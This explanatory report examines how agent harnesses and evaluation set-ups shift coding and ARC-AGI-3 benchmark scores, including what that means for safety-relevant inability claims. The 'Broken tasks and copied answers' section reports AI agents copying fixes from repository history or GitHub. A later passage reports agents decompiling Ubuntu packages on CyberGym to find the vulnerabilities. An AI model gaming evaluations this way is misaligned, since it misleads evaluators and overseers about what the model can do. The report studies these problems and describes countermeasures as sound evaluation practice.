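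*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) compares three open-source harnesses, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, using two models. Each model made one attempt in each harness at 50 tasks from Alibaba's Terminal-Bench Pro, a 400-task benchmark separate from Terminal-Bench. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% in Goose and 50% in each of the others. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% in Goose and 46% in each of the others. That 8-point gap is the largest they found, and its 95% interval runs from 0 to 18 points. With only 50 tasks, they could easily have missed a gap of the size seen on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard.

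OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens as Goose for each task solved, or 1.15 million against 28,000 with Qwen. Part of this gap is probably a difference in counting. Goose's figure works out to roughly 750 tokens per turn, which is implausibly low for an agent that sends the model its whole history every turn, while OpenCode's works out to about 26,000. Vats and Golev used each harness's own count and acknowledge that the harnesses may count differently, but they consider the 40-fold ratio robust.

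In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models through Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 tasks from SWE-bench. They also reran the same harness unchanged, a control that most comparisons lack. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed the result of 13% of tasks in a typical comparison, the same share as rerunning the same harness. Switching models changed 26%.

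Four of the models also attempted the 447 easier tasks, which is enough to measure small gaps between harnesses. Eight of the 12 differences were within 5 points, with 90% confidence. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, even though Claude Code sends the model about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions at every step, compared with about 800 for mini-SWE-agent. With Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code led by about 2 points, but the lead was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

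With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another on the first run. On the second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. When the two runs were combined, no difference between the harnesses was significant.

Each exception was specific to one model. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. When one of its replies reached the length limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue and OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended that way, and 33 of them failed. Raising the limit recovered some of the affected tasks, but too few for statistical certainty. On the hardest tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent.

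The most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest with GLM-5.3-Flash, but only 8% more with Opus 5.5.

### Why the findings differ

The studies compared different kinds of harness. Liu and Han took three finished, widely used products and equalised their step limits and network access. Vats and Golev gave their three harnesses nearly the same system prompt and a shared set of working instructions, which removed some of the usual differences between harnesses. On the version 2.0 leaderboard, teams could tune their harnesses to the tasks they were competing on. It isn't surprising that the leaderboard had by far the widest spread of the three.

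Large gaps often occur because a harness connects poorly to the model or the benchmark. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Luna's sharp drop in Grok Build could have a similar cause. Training may also contribute. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on one harness lost up to 29 points in another, while models without that training varied far less.

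Time limits also matter. The 29.9-point gap between Codex and Terminus 2 closed with a larger budget. Liu and Han's agents had up to 300 steps, and few ran out of time. Liu and Han's tasks also left less room for differences between harnesses, because Opus 5.5 solved more than 93% of the easier set in every harness.

Reasoning settings may explain the 28-point effect Starace found on GAIA. He ran every model with reasoning switched off, and two of his three harnesses added a separate planning stage that could partly replace reasoning. Similarly, Liu and Han found that switching off reasoning in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B lowered its score by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but not in the two larger harnesses, though the drop was only five of 45 tasks. Starace's simplest harness also had different web tools from the other two, so his comparison did not fully isolate harness design.

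Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness, but the results did not bear this out. On the harder GAIA tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest gap and GPT-5.5 one of the smallest, at 6 points. CORE-Agent is further evidence against the prediction, since it kept up with Claude Code on Opus 4.1 but fell far behind on Opus 4.5. Even when the average effect is small, the harness can still matter for a single model. Liu and Han's near-zero averages come from the same experiments as the 9-point deficit for Qwen3.8-27B.

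## SWE-bench and system-card scores under custom and standard scaffolds

Many evaluators never run the developer's product. They compare a score from their own harness with the developer's figure from a launch post or a system card (the developer's document on a new model's abilities and risks). The two scores may differ because of the harness, but also because of different tasks, more attempts or a bigger budget. SWE-bench is useful for learning to separate these causes because many groups have published scores for the same models on it.

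### Two benchmarks and two standard harnesses

Each SWE-bench task comes from a past change to a real software project. The agent receives the code from before the change and a description of the problem, but never sees the grading tests. When it finishes, the benchmark runs tests that the old code fails and a correct fix should pass, and tests that the old code passes and the fixed code should still pass. The agent solves the task only if all of them pass.

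OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original SWE-bench tasks and kept 500, all from 12 Python projects, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI, is harder. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public, from 41 projects. The average solution changes 107 lines across four files.

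Independent testers mostly use two standard harnesses. SWE-agent gives the model special commands for viewing and editing files, and mini-SWE-agent gives it only a command line. The SWE-bench team runs mini-SWE-agent on every model for its "Bash Only" leaderboard. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed new results from this leaderboard because they were not self-reported by the AI companies.

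SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent often produce similar scores, but not for every model. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)* lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 78.2% in SWE-agent and 77.8% in mini-SWE-agent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 76% and 68.4%. An evaluator who compared the harnesses only with Opus 4.5 would have missed the larger gap with Sonnet 4.5.

### Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two scores

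In early 2025 Anthropic published two SWE-bench Verified scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet*, a set of notes on the release, the model scored 63.7% in the ordinary set-up and 70.3% in a high-compute one that ran attempts in parallel and ranked them. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet* showed both scores in a chart and referred readers to an appendix for the scaffolding.

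The 6.6-point difference more likely came from making extra attempts and choosing among them than from better tools. Data Phoenix's *Anthropic raises the stakes in the generative AI race* reports that the higher score came from a model with just a command line and a file-editing tool. Anthropic had also kept its harness for the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet minimal, leaving as much control as possible to the model.

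Both scores also leave out 11 of the 500 tasks because those tasks did not run on Anthropic's infrastructure. A score of 63.7% on the other 489 is about 311 tasks solved, or 62.3% of 500. According to Future AGI's *Coding Agent Harness Benchmarks* (2026), an Epoch AI review from June 2025 also gave the model's starting score as 62.3%, rising to 70.2% with a custom scaffold. That is a rise of 7.9 points instead of 6.6, probably because the first score is out of 500 tasks and the second out of 489.

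### What to reconcile first

Before blaming a harness for a gap, an evaluator has to reconcile at least five things.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports running 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and Anthropic ran 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Leaving out a few tasks usually changes the score by about a point, unless those tasks are unusually hard. The safest comparison uses only the tasks both sides ran.

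AI Stats' *SWE-Bench Pro* lists its 52% for Opus 4.5 as an average of five attempts. Averaging makes a score steadier than one from a single attempt, but not systematically higher.

Selecting among several attempts raises the score. If a model solves a task on 30% of attempts, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. A perfect selection method would therefore score 83%, random selection would score 30%, and a real ranking method falls somewhere between. This is fair elicitation if the ranking uses only information that a user would have, but not if it uses the hidden tests.

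Scale's results for GPT-5 in SWE-agent suggest how much limits on turns and cost can affect scores. When Scale introduced SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5 scored 23.3% on the public tasks. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, a page of early runs with 250 turns and no cost limit, lists GPT-5 at 36.3% with high reasoning effort. Scale Labs now lists it at 41.78%. Some rows on Scale's leaderboard come from runs with a 50-turn cap and a cost limit, so similar limits may explain much of the rise from 23.3% to 36.3%. The further rise to 41.78% has no obvious cause.

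Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, ran the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B in Claude Code on SWE-bench Verified, where it scored 42.8%. When they asked it to write a short repair plan first and then follow it, it scored 48.2%. The second run changed more than the prompt, since the planning stage also gave the model extra turns to explore the code.

### Nine scores for Claude Opus 4.5

Opus 4.5's scores on SWE-bench Pro show how quickly these differences accumulate. Scale ran the model in SWE-agent. *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro* (Joobandi, 2026) reports runs in Claude Code, Cursor and Auggie, which is sold by Joobandi's company, Augment Code. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the nonprofit research organisation Center for AI Safety (CAIS), uses Terminal-Bench's neutral agent, Terminus 2, and also quotes Anthropic's own figure. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench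 Pro 1.0 (test)* gives two more scores, and a chart by the software company Quesma (2026) gives another.

| Source of the score | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Scale Labs | SWE-agent | 45.89% ± 3.60 |
| Joobandi | Claude Code | 49.75% |
| Wizwand | Mini-SWE-agent | 50.2% |
| Joobandi | Cursor | 50.21% |
| CAIS | Terminus 2 | 51.4% |
| Anthropic, quoted by CAIS | Anthropic's set-up | 51.6% |
| Wizwand | SWE-agent | 51.6% |
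| Joobandi | Auggie | 51.80% |
| Quesma, from a self-reported score | Claude Code | 55.4% |

The 5.9-point gap between Scale's run and Auggie may not be due to a better harness, because scores for the same harness differ by almost as much. The two Claude Code scores are 5.7 points apart, and so are the two SWE-agent scores. Wizwand's SWE-agent figure equals Anthropic's own, so it may simply repeat it. But Wizwand also lists Sonnet 4.5 at 50.5% in SWE-agent, where Scale Labs has 43.6%. If these are separate runs, somebody got 6 or 7 points more out of SWE-agent than Scale did, which suggests that settings matter at least as much as the harness.

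Only Joobandi's three runs share a tester and a set-up. Auggie solved 15 more of the 731 tasks than Claude Code. By the McNemar test, that lead is significant only if the two agents' results differed on fewer than about 59 tasks, or 8%. Liu and Han found that rerunning the same harness changed 13% of results, though on a harder selection of tasks. The order of the three products could therefore easily be due to chance. The vendor's own product also came first.

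Based on the published figures, an evaluator with a SWE-agent score of 45.89% has reason to suspect that the harness falls a few points short. To find out, the evaluator would need to run Claude Code on the same tasks and machines, with the same limits.

### Rerunning the product to check the developer's figure

CAIS wanted to use Terminus 2 as a standard harness for its public dashboard. To validate the set-up, it also ran three of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models in Codex at the highest reasoning effort. Every task had 8 processors, 16 GB of memory and a 100-minute limit.

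| Model | Terminus 2 | Codex | Developer's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | not run | 53.4% |

GPT-5.4 scored 7.2 points lower in Terminus 2 than OpenAI had reported. Switching to Codex recovered 4.2 of those points, and the other 3.0 came from something else, such as infrastructure, prompts or luck. For the nano model, switching to Codex closed nearly all of the 15-point gap.

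The 4.2-point gap for GPT-5.4 is about 31 tasks. It is statistically significant only if the two runs disagreed on fewer than about a third of the tasks, which is plausible but can't be checked from the totals. The gaps for the two smaller models are far too large to be due to chance. CAIS also found a 25-point gap for the older GPT-5. The smaller and older models therefore depended on Codex the most. An evaluator who tested the nano model only in Terminus 2 would have missed more than a quarter of what it could do in Codex.

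Opus 4.6, by contrast, scored 3.3 points higher in Terminus 2 than Anthropic had reported. A model can therefore score higher than its developer reports, so an evaluator who matches the developer's figure can't assume that the harness has elicited the model's full capability.

Scale Labs and CAIS also ranked GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 in opposite orders, though each organisation ran both models in one simple harness. Scale Labs used mini-SWE-agent and got 59.1% for GPT-5.4 and 51.9% for Opus 4.6, a 7-point lead for GPT-5.4. In CAIS's Terminus 2 runs, Opus 4.6 led by 6 points. A standard harness removes one difference between models, but a model can still suit one standard harness better than another.

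Scale has also compared harnesses on SWE Atlas, a benchmark of questions about large codebases. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* lists GPT-5.4 at 40.8% in Codex and 36.3% in mini-SWE-agent, and Opus 4.6 at 33.3% in Claude Code and 30% in mini-SWE-agent. Both models scored higher in the shipped products, but Future AGI says the benchmark has 124 tasks, so the differences are about six tasks for GPT-5.4 and four for Opus 4.6.

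### Broken tasks and copied answers

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. Its engineers had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the task never mentioned. One required a function called get_annotation, so correct fixes that used another name failed. Others checked for features missing from the description. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce parts of the original tasks or fixes from memory.

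OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation later that year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and 200 were judged broken. Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall. The flaws include overly strict tests, task descriptions that omit requirements or mislead, and tests that let an incomplete fix pass.

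Like the grading errors in CORE-Bench, most of these flaws shrink the measured differences between harnesses, because both harnesses fail a task whose tests reject every correct fix, and both pass one whose tests accept almost anything. If 30% of tasks are broken in this way and one harness is 10 points better on the sound ones, the gap on the whole benchmark will be only 7 points. A 5-point non-inferiority margin on the whole benchmark would then allow a shortfall of about 7 points on the sound tasks. An evaluator can correct for this by dropping the flagged tasks before the comparison and using the smaller task count in the power calculation.

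However, some broken tasks give the two harnesses different results. Human reviewers blamed tests that check too little in 9.4% of the benchmark, which leaves 24.7% broken in ways that should make correct work fail. An agent that failed all of those tasks could score at most 75.3%, but the best models reached 80.3%. Models therefore pass some tasks they should fail, whether by guessing the expected detail, remembering it or finding it.

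The fix can be easy to find because the containers for some SWE-bench Pro tasks hold the project's version history, which includes it. CAIS collected runs in which agents found the fix in the history or looked for it on GitHub. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its rankings after it caught models doing the same. Any harness with an unrestricted command line allows this, and a harness that encourages the model to explore may allow more of it.

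CAIS fixed the problem by replacing the commit history with a single starting commit and blocking GitHub's addresses. It warns that the versions in Harbor's official registry may still lack these changes, so an evaluator who uses Harbor for a paired run should check. If Scale's containers left the history in place, fixes copied from it might also explain part of GPT-5.4's surprisingly high score in mini-SWE-agent.

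### One open model in eight configurations

The fullest comparison of harnesses by a developer is in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It reports one model's scores in Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode, the open-source coding agent Pi, mini-SWE-agent and three modes of DeepSeek's own harness. DeepSeek kept the sampling settings and tasks the same and allowed at most 500 steps. It made eight attempts per task on DeepSWE and three on Terminal-Bench 2.1. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* explains that people write the problems and tests for DeepSWE, a newer coding benchmark, from scratch instead of taking them from past repairs, which avoids some of SWE-bench's weaknesses.

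| Harness | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-SWE-agent | 74.2% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek Harness, Minimal (command line only) | 72.6% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek Harness, Standard (26 tools) | 70.5% | 85.8% |
| Claude Code | 69.8% | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek Harness, PTC (the model writes programs that call tools) | 67.6% | 85.8% |
| Pi | 66.2% | 86.1% |
| Codex | 65.6% | 84.1% |
| OpenCode | 65.5% | 85.0% |

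DeepSeek concludes that the model's abilities transfer well between harnesses. That seems too favorable a reading of the DeepSWE results, where the best and worst scores are 8.7 points apart. With 113 tasks and eight attempts each, rerunning the same tasks would typically change the difference between two scores by only about 2 points, so variation between runs doesn't explain the gap. The gap is also larger than the 5-point margin used as an example earlier.

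The two harnesses with only a command line scored higher than the others on both benchmarks. In DeepSeek's harness, going from one tool to 26 lowered the score by 2 points on DeepSWE and 5 on Terminal-Bench. This agrees with Barbaste and colleagues' view that the extra components in production systems do little to raise scores. An evaluator testing this model in mini-SWE-agent would easily have passed a comparison with Claude Code or Codex.

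This ranking may not hold under other conditions. All these runs used maximum reasoning effort. At low effort on DeepSWE, the Minimal mode started behind both Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent and caught up by using far more tokens. Codex ran with adapted tool descriptions, which may have lowered its score. Liu and Han tested the same model on the hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks and found OpenCode 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent, the reverse of DeepSeek's result.

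DeepSeek's choice of harness also affects its headline claims. Its main results table uses mini-SWE-agent for DeepSWE, because that is the benchmark's official set-up, and DeepSeek's own Minimal mode for Terminal-Bench. These harnesses gave the model its highest reported score on each benchmark. Its 74.2% on DeepSWE is slightly above Claude Opus 5 (74.0%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (73.0%). Its score of 69.8% with Claude Code would have put it behind both.

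DeepSeek also ran four versions of Claude Code, to see how much the product's updates matter.

| Claude Code version | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1.105 | 68.4% | 87.3% |
| 2.1.238 | 68.7% | 88.4% |
| 2.1.251 | 69.8% | 88.0% |
| 2.1.259 | 68.6% | 87.6% |

The scores differ by at most 1.4 points on DeepSWE and 1.1 on Terminal-Bench, which could be due to chance. This is reassuring, since GPT-5.1's CORE-Bench score dropped sharply between two versions of Codex. But Anthropic writes its updates for Claude models, and an update that helps or hurts a new Claude model may not affect DeepSeek's model.

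### Models trained in one harness

DeepSeek credits its model's steady performance to training data from many harnesses. Thangarajah and colleagues studied open models, for which much of the public training data comes from one open-source harness, OpenHands. They ran four models fine-tuned for coding, and their two base models, in other harnesses on SWE-bench Verified. Two of the four were fine-tuned on OpenHands sessions, and one, Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1, on sessions in a wide mix of formats.

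| Model | Mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (base) | 8.0% | 18.4% | 23.2% | 29.0% |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 37.6% | 8.4% | 44.2% | 52.6% |
| SERA-32B | 26.4% | 35.8% | 33.4% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 | 15.6% | 26.2% | 50.8% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (base) | 14.0% | 27.6% | 26.8% | 25.2% |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | 20.4% | 35.8% | 46.0% | 49.7% |

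Every fine-tuned model did much worse in at least one other harness. Varied training data did not prevent this for Nex-N1, which matched its OpenHands score in Claude Code but scored 24 points lower in OpenCode and 35 lower in mini-SWE-agent. The worst failure was SWE-Lego's in OpenCode, which could not read the format of its tool calls, so most of its attempts there contained no usable action. Two other models at first failed completely in Claude Code because its fixed context length conflicted with the one they had trained on, and the researchers had to work around this before scoring them.

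Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning causes the divergence, since the base models' scores spread less. This is true in percentage points but doubtful proportionally, because Qwen3-32B lost 72% of its OpenHands score in mini-SWE-agent, a larger share than any of the three models built on it. The OpenHands column is also weak evidence. Its scores for all four fine-tuned models were reported by others, while the researchers ran the other three columns themselves with a limit of 100 turns. The gaps may therefore include differences in set-up that an evaluator needs to reconcile.

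A second experiment from the same study avoids this problem. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B on 576 successful Claude Code sessions, then tested it in three harnesses under the same limits. Its score rose from 42.8% to 52.8% in Claude Code, from 46.0% to 47.6% in OpenCode, and from 35.4% to 39.2% in mini-SWE-agent. The model had scored highest in OpenCode before the training, but afterwards it scored 5 points higher in Claude Code than in OpenCode.

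A paired comparison of harnesses on one version of a model may not apply to a fine-tuned version. This matters for inability claims, because the stricter ones require the model to fail even after fine-tuning on the proxy tasks. If evaluators fine-tune the model in their own harness, they should compare harnesses again afterwards. The study used only models of about 30 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether frontier models depend this much on their training harness.

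### Scores that support a safety argument

OpenAI says that its benchmark results feed into decisions under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to manage dangerous capabilities, and that flawed tests can misrepresent a safety case. The claims a score can support depend on why the developer chose the harness. Future AGI, which sells evaluation software, summarises a distinction in OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators between controlled comparisons and claims about capability under strong elicitation. A controlled comparison is meant to show which of two systems is better, so the evaluator keeps the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and picks the harness or harnesses in advance. A claim about capability under strong elicitation concerns what a system can do when the set-up is designed to bring out its best credible performance.

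CAIS's Terminus 2 scores come from a controlled comparison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 70.3% is closer to strong elicitation, which is needed to support a claim that a model can't do something. If a developer reports only the standard score, readers can't tell how much better the model could do with a stronger harness.

The difference can be large. The playbook cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%. Future AGI also describes an August 2026 study, *Same Model, Different Harness*, which changed how a harness handles long histories and stalled work. With a small context window, the model solved 72 of 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks in the new harness, compared with 43 in the old one. Three other models also improved, although the harness wasn't tuned for them.

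After CORE-Bench, Kapoor asked companies to name the harness behind every score, but the name alone would not have explained the two SWE-agent scores for Opus 4.5. A useful system card would also give the harness version, the tasks run, the number of attempts and any selection among them, the budget, the prompts, and the steps taken to stop agents from finding the answers. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* comes close, with version numbers for most of the harnesses, the tools in each, the step limit and the number of attempts. DeepSeek also removed version histories and cut off internet access, but still caught agents cheating. On CyberGym, a security benchmark, some agents decompiled Ubuntu's software packages to find the vulnerabilities.

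## ARC-AGI-3 with a generic harness and with the settings OpenAI ships

Moving a model from a research harness to a product changes its tools, prompts, limits and memory all at once, so the comparison seldom shows which change raised the score. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a narrower experiment that kept the model and tasks the same, gave the model no tools in either run, and changed how much of its own history the model could see. The score almost tripled. In September, the benchmark's designers tested a newer OpenAI model both ways on their private tasks. It scored 62.7% at best in their generic harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's memory settings.

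### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation created and describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game shows a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, and the player presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score for each level depends on how many actions the player needs, compared with a baseline from ten members of the public who tried the game for the first time. An agent that matches the baseline gets full marks for the level. The ratio is squared, so an agent that needs twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with six levels, an agent that completes only the first can't score more than 1/21, or about 5%.

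The 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games contain 183 levels, according to *Schema* (2026), a study of an agent that plays them. ARC Prize tests commercial models on another 55 "semi-private" games and reserves a further 55 for its competition. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5% on the semi-private games.

ARC Prize said its official leaderboard would not use a harness, meaning software prepared for the games. The leaderboard still has a harness in the sense used here, but ARC Prize made it as plain as it could. The harness gives the model no tools, and its short prompt includes the sentence "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn."

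### What the model can see at turn 50

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders write that the score puzzled them because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. ARC Prize had already studied 160 replays and reasoning traces from two earlier models for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. That study prompted OpenAI to read some of Sol's attempts, and OpenAI blamed two features of the harness for the score.

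The first was that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Reasoning models work through a problem in private messages before they reply. Sol could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had written beside them, but not the plans and deductions behind those moves, so it had to interpret the game again on every turn.

The second was rolling truncation. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages to make room for new ones.

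Suppose that on turn 3 the model clicks a blue square, sees a wall disappear, and reasons that blue squares open walls. A frame has 4,096 cells. If each cell takes one character, the window holds frames from at most 42 turns, and fewer if a move triggers an animation of several frames. By turn 50 the harness has deleted the frames from at least the first eight turns. The model can no longer see that the wall disappeared, and it lost its reasoning about the wall on turn 4. It knows what blue squares do only if it wrote that in a reply and kept copying the note forward, or if it can work it out again from later frames.

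ChatGPT and Codex use different settings from the generic harness. They keep the model's private reasoning messages in the conversation, which a developer can also do by passing the previous response's identifier with each new request to OpenAI's Responses API, the interface through which programs call its models. They also summarise the conversation, as Claude Code does, instead of truncating it. This is called compaction. At turn 50, the model would see the recent frames along with its reasoning about them. Its deduction about blue squares would still be there in full or, if compaction had already taken place, probably in the summary. Truncation always removes the oldest part first, whereas a summary may preserve what the model learned early on. The model often needs that information in a game whose later levels build on the mechanics of the earlier ones.

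### OpenAI's test on the public games

OpenAI rebuilt the ARC-AGI-3 harness on its Responses API with both settings switched on, then ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games. The model scored 13.3% in the official harness and 38.3% in OpenAI's version, where it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

The saving in tokens supports OpenAI's account of what went wrong. A model that doesn't have to work out the game again each turn should think less before each move, and OpenAI saw this as soon as it retained the reasoning. In the game OpenAI chose to illustrate the result, Sol completed all six levels with the new settings, while no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

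ARC-AGI-3 squares the efficiency ratio, so a model that goes from twice the human number of actions on a level to 1.2 times raises its score for that level from 25% to 69%. A threefold score therefore doesn't mean that the model solved three times as many levels.

This is a cleaner experiment than most of the paired runs described so far. When GPT-5.4 gained 44 points on CORE-Bench by moving from CORE-Agent to Codex, nobody could say how much of the gain came from the tools, the instructions or the memory. Here the model had no command line, to-do list or subagents in either run. But OpenAI changed the interface through which it called the model, and it gives no score for either setting alone, so the 25 points can only be credited to the two settings together.

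OpenAI also tested its own model, with settings it had designed, five days after Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had taken the record. Anyone can repeat the comparison on the public games with ARC Prize's tool for running the benchmark, documented in *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*. This would give 25 pairs of scores. In a sign test, which counts only which harness did better on each game, one harness would have to win at least 18 of the 25 to reach p < 0.05, assuming no ties. Repeating the comparison on the private games is harder because ARC Prize releases results for individual games only for the public set, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3*.

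OpenAI's 38.3% for Sol can't be compared with the 30.16% for Opus 5 in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), though some coverage did so, including the headline of The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's score comes from the public games and Opus 5's from the semi-private ones, and Sol did worse on the semi-private games than on the public ones in the same harness. ARC Prize's accounts of the two sets conflict. The benchmark paper describes the private games as much harder, while ARC Prize's current testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones.

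### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize ran it on the semi-private games in two harnesses. In the generic Standard harness, the model carries forward whatever notes it chooses. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that the model's developer built. For Astra, these are the two settings OpenAI tested in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost at each level of reasoning effort.

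| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Adapter's lead (points) | Standard cost ($ thousand) | Adapter cost ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | 50 | 23 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | 38 | 21 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | 48 | 19 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | 41 | 19 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | 37 | 18 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | 26 | 17 |

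These figures are better evidence than OpenAI's July result, because ARC Prize ran the tests itself on games that OpenAI could not have tuned the settings to. ARC Prize runs each configuration only once, but chance can't plausibly explain gaps of 36 to 80 points over 55 games. The adapter's scores are so close to 100% that the benchmark may understate the difference.

With reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Raising the reasoning effort in the Standard harness would have improved a low score, but by far less than changing how the harness handles memory.

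In that row, reasoning effort was set to none, so there should have been little private reasoning to retain, yet the adapter added 61.5 points. Compaction, or another difference between the two harnesses, may therefore matter more for Astra than retained reasoning does. ARC Prize didn't test the two settings separately.

The Standard scores are also odd because Astra did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort. One guess is that a model that can't reason privately may do more of its reasoning in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. Reading the replies at both settings would be an easy way to check this.

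Astra coped with the Standard harness far better than Sol did. ARC Prize found that it took notes in its own dense shorthand, recording the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and the steps still to come. One note lists three moves as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". A strong model can sometimes make up for a fault in its harness, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when it replaced broken links on CORE-Bench, but Astra did so only partly. Its most expensive adapter run cost less than its cheapest Standard run, and on the games it completed in both harnesses at the same effort, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens. All twelve runs cost more than the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy.

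Many reports of the launch compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the first figure comes from the adapter and the second from the Standard harness, and that TNW's own launch coverage made the same mistake. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement in under two months.

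### Fair comparison or full elicitation

ARC Prize now publishes and labels both kinds of score because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, and ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter shows how well a model does with the features its provider designed for it.

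François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize and designed the benchmark, had made a similar distinction in his July reply to OpenAI, The Decoder reports. He would accept general-purpose settings that the provider did not develop for ARC-AGI-3 and that every customer can use, but not harnesses custom-made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He granted that this creates "a potential parity issue" between providers, but thought it tolerable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. Parity was already in dispute, partly over whether ARC Prize had called OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already offered. If it had, its harness was not neutral between the two providers.

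To claim that a model is unable to do something, an evaluator needs at least the adapter's score. The claim is about one model, so it doesn't matter whether a rival had the same settings. Suppose ARC-AGI-3 measured something dangerous and the threshold was 80%. An evaluator using the Standard harness would have reported that Astra stayed safely below the threshold at every level of reasoning effort, but any developer paying for the API could have passed it using documented features. The evaluator's claim would have been false even though the harness was fair between models.

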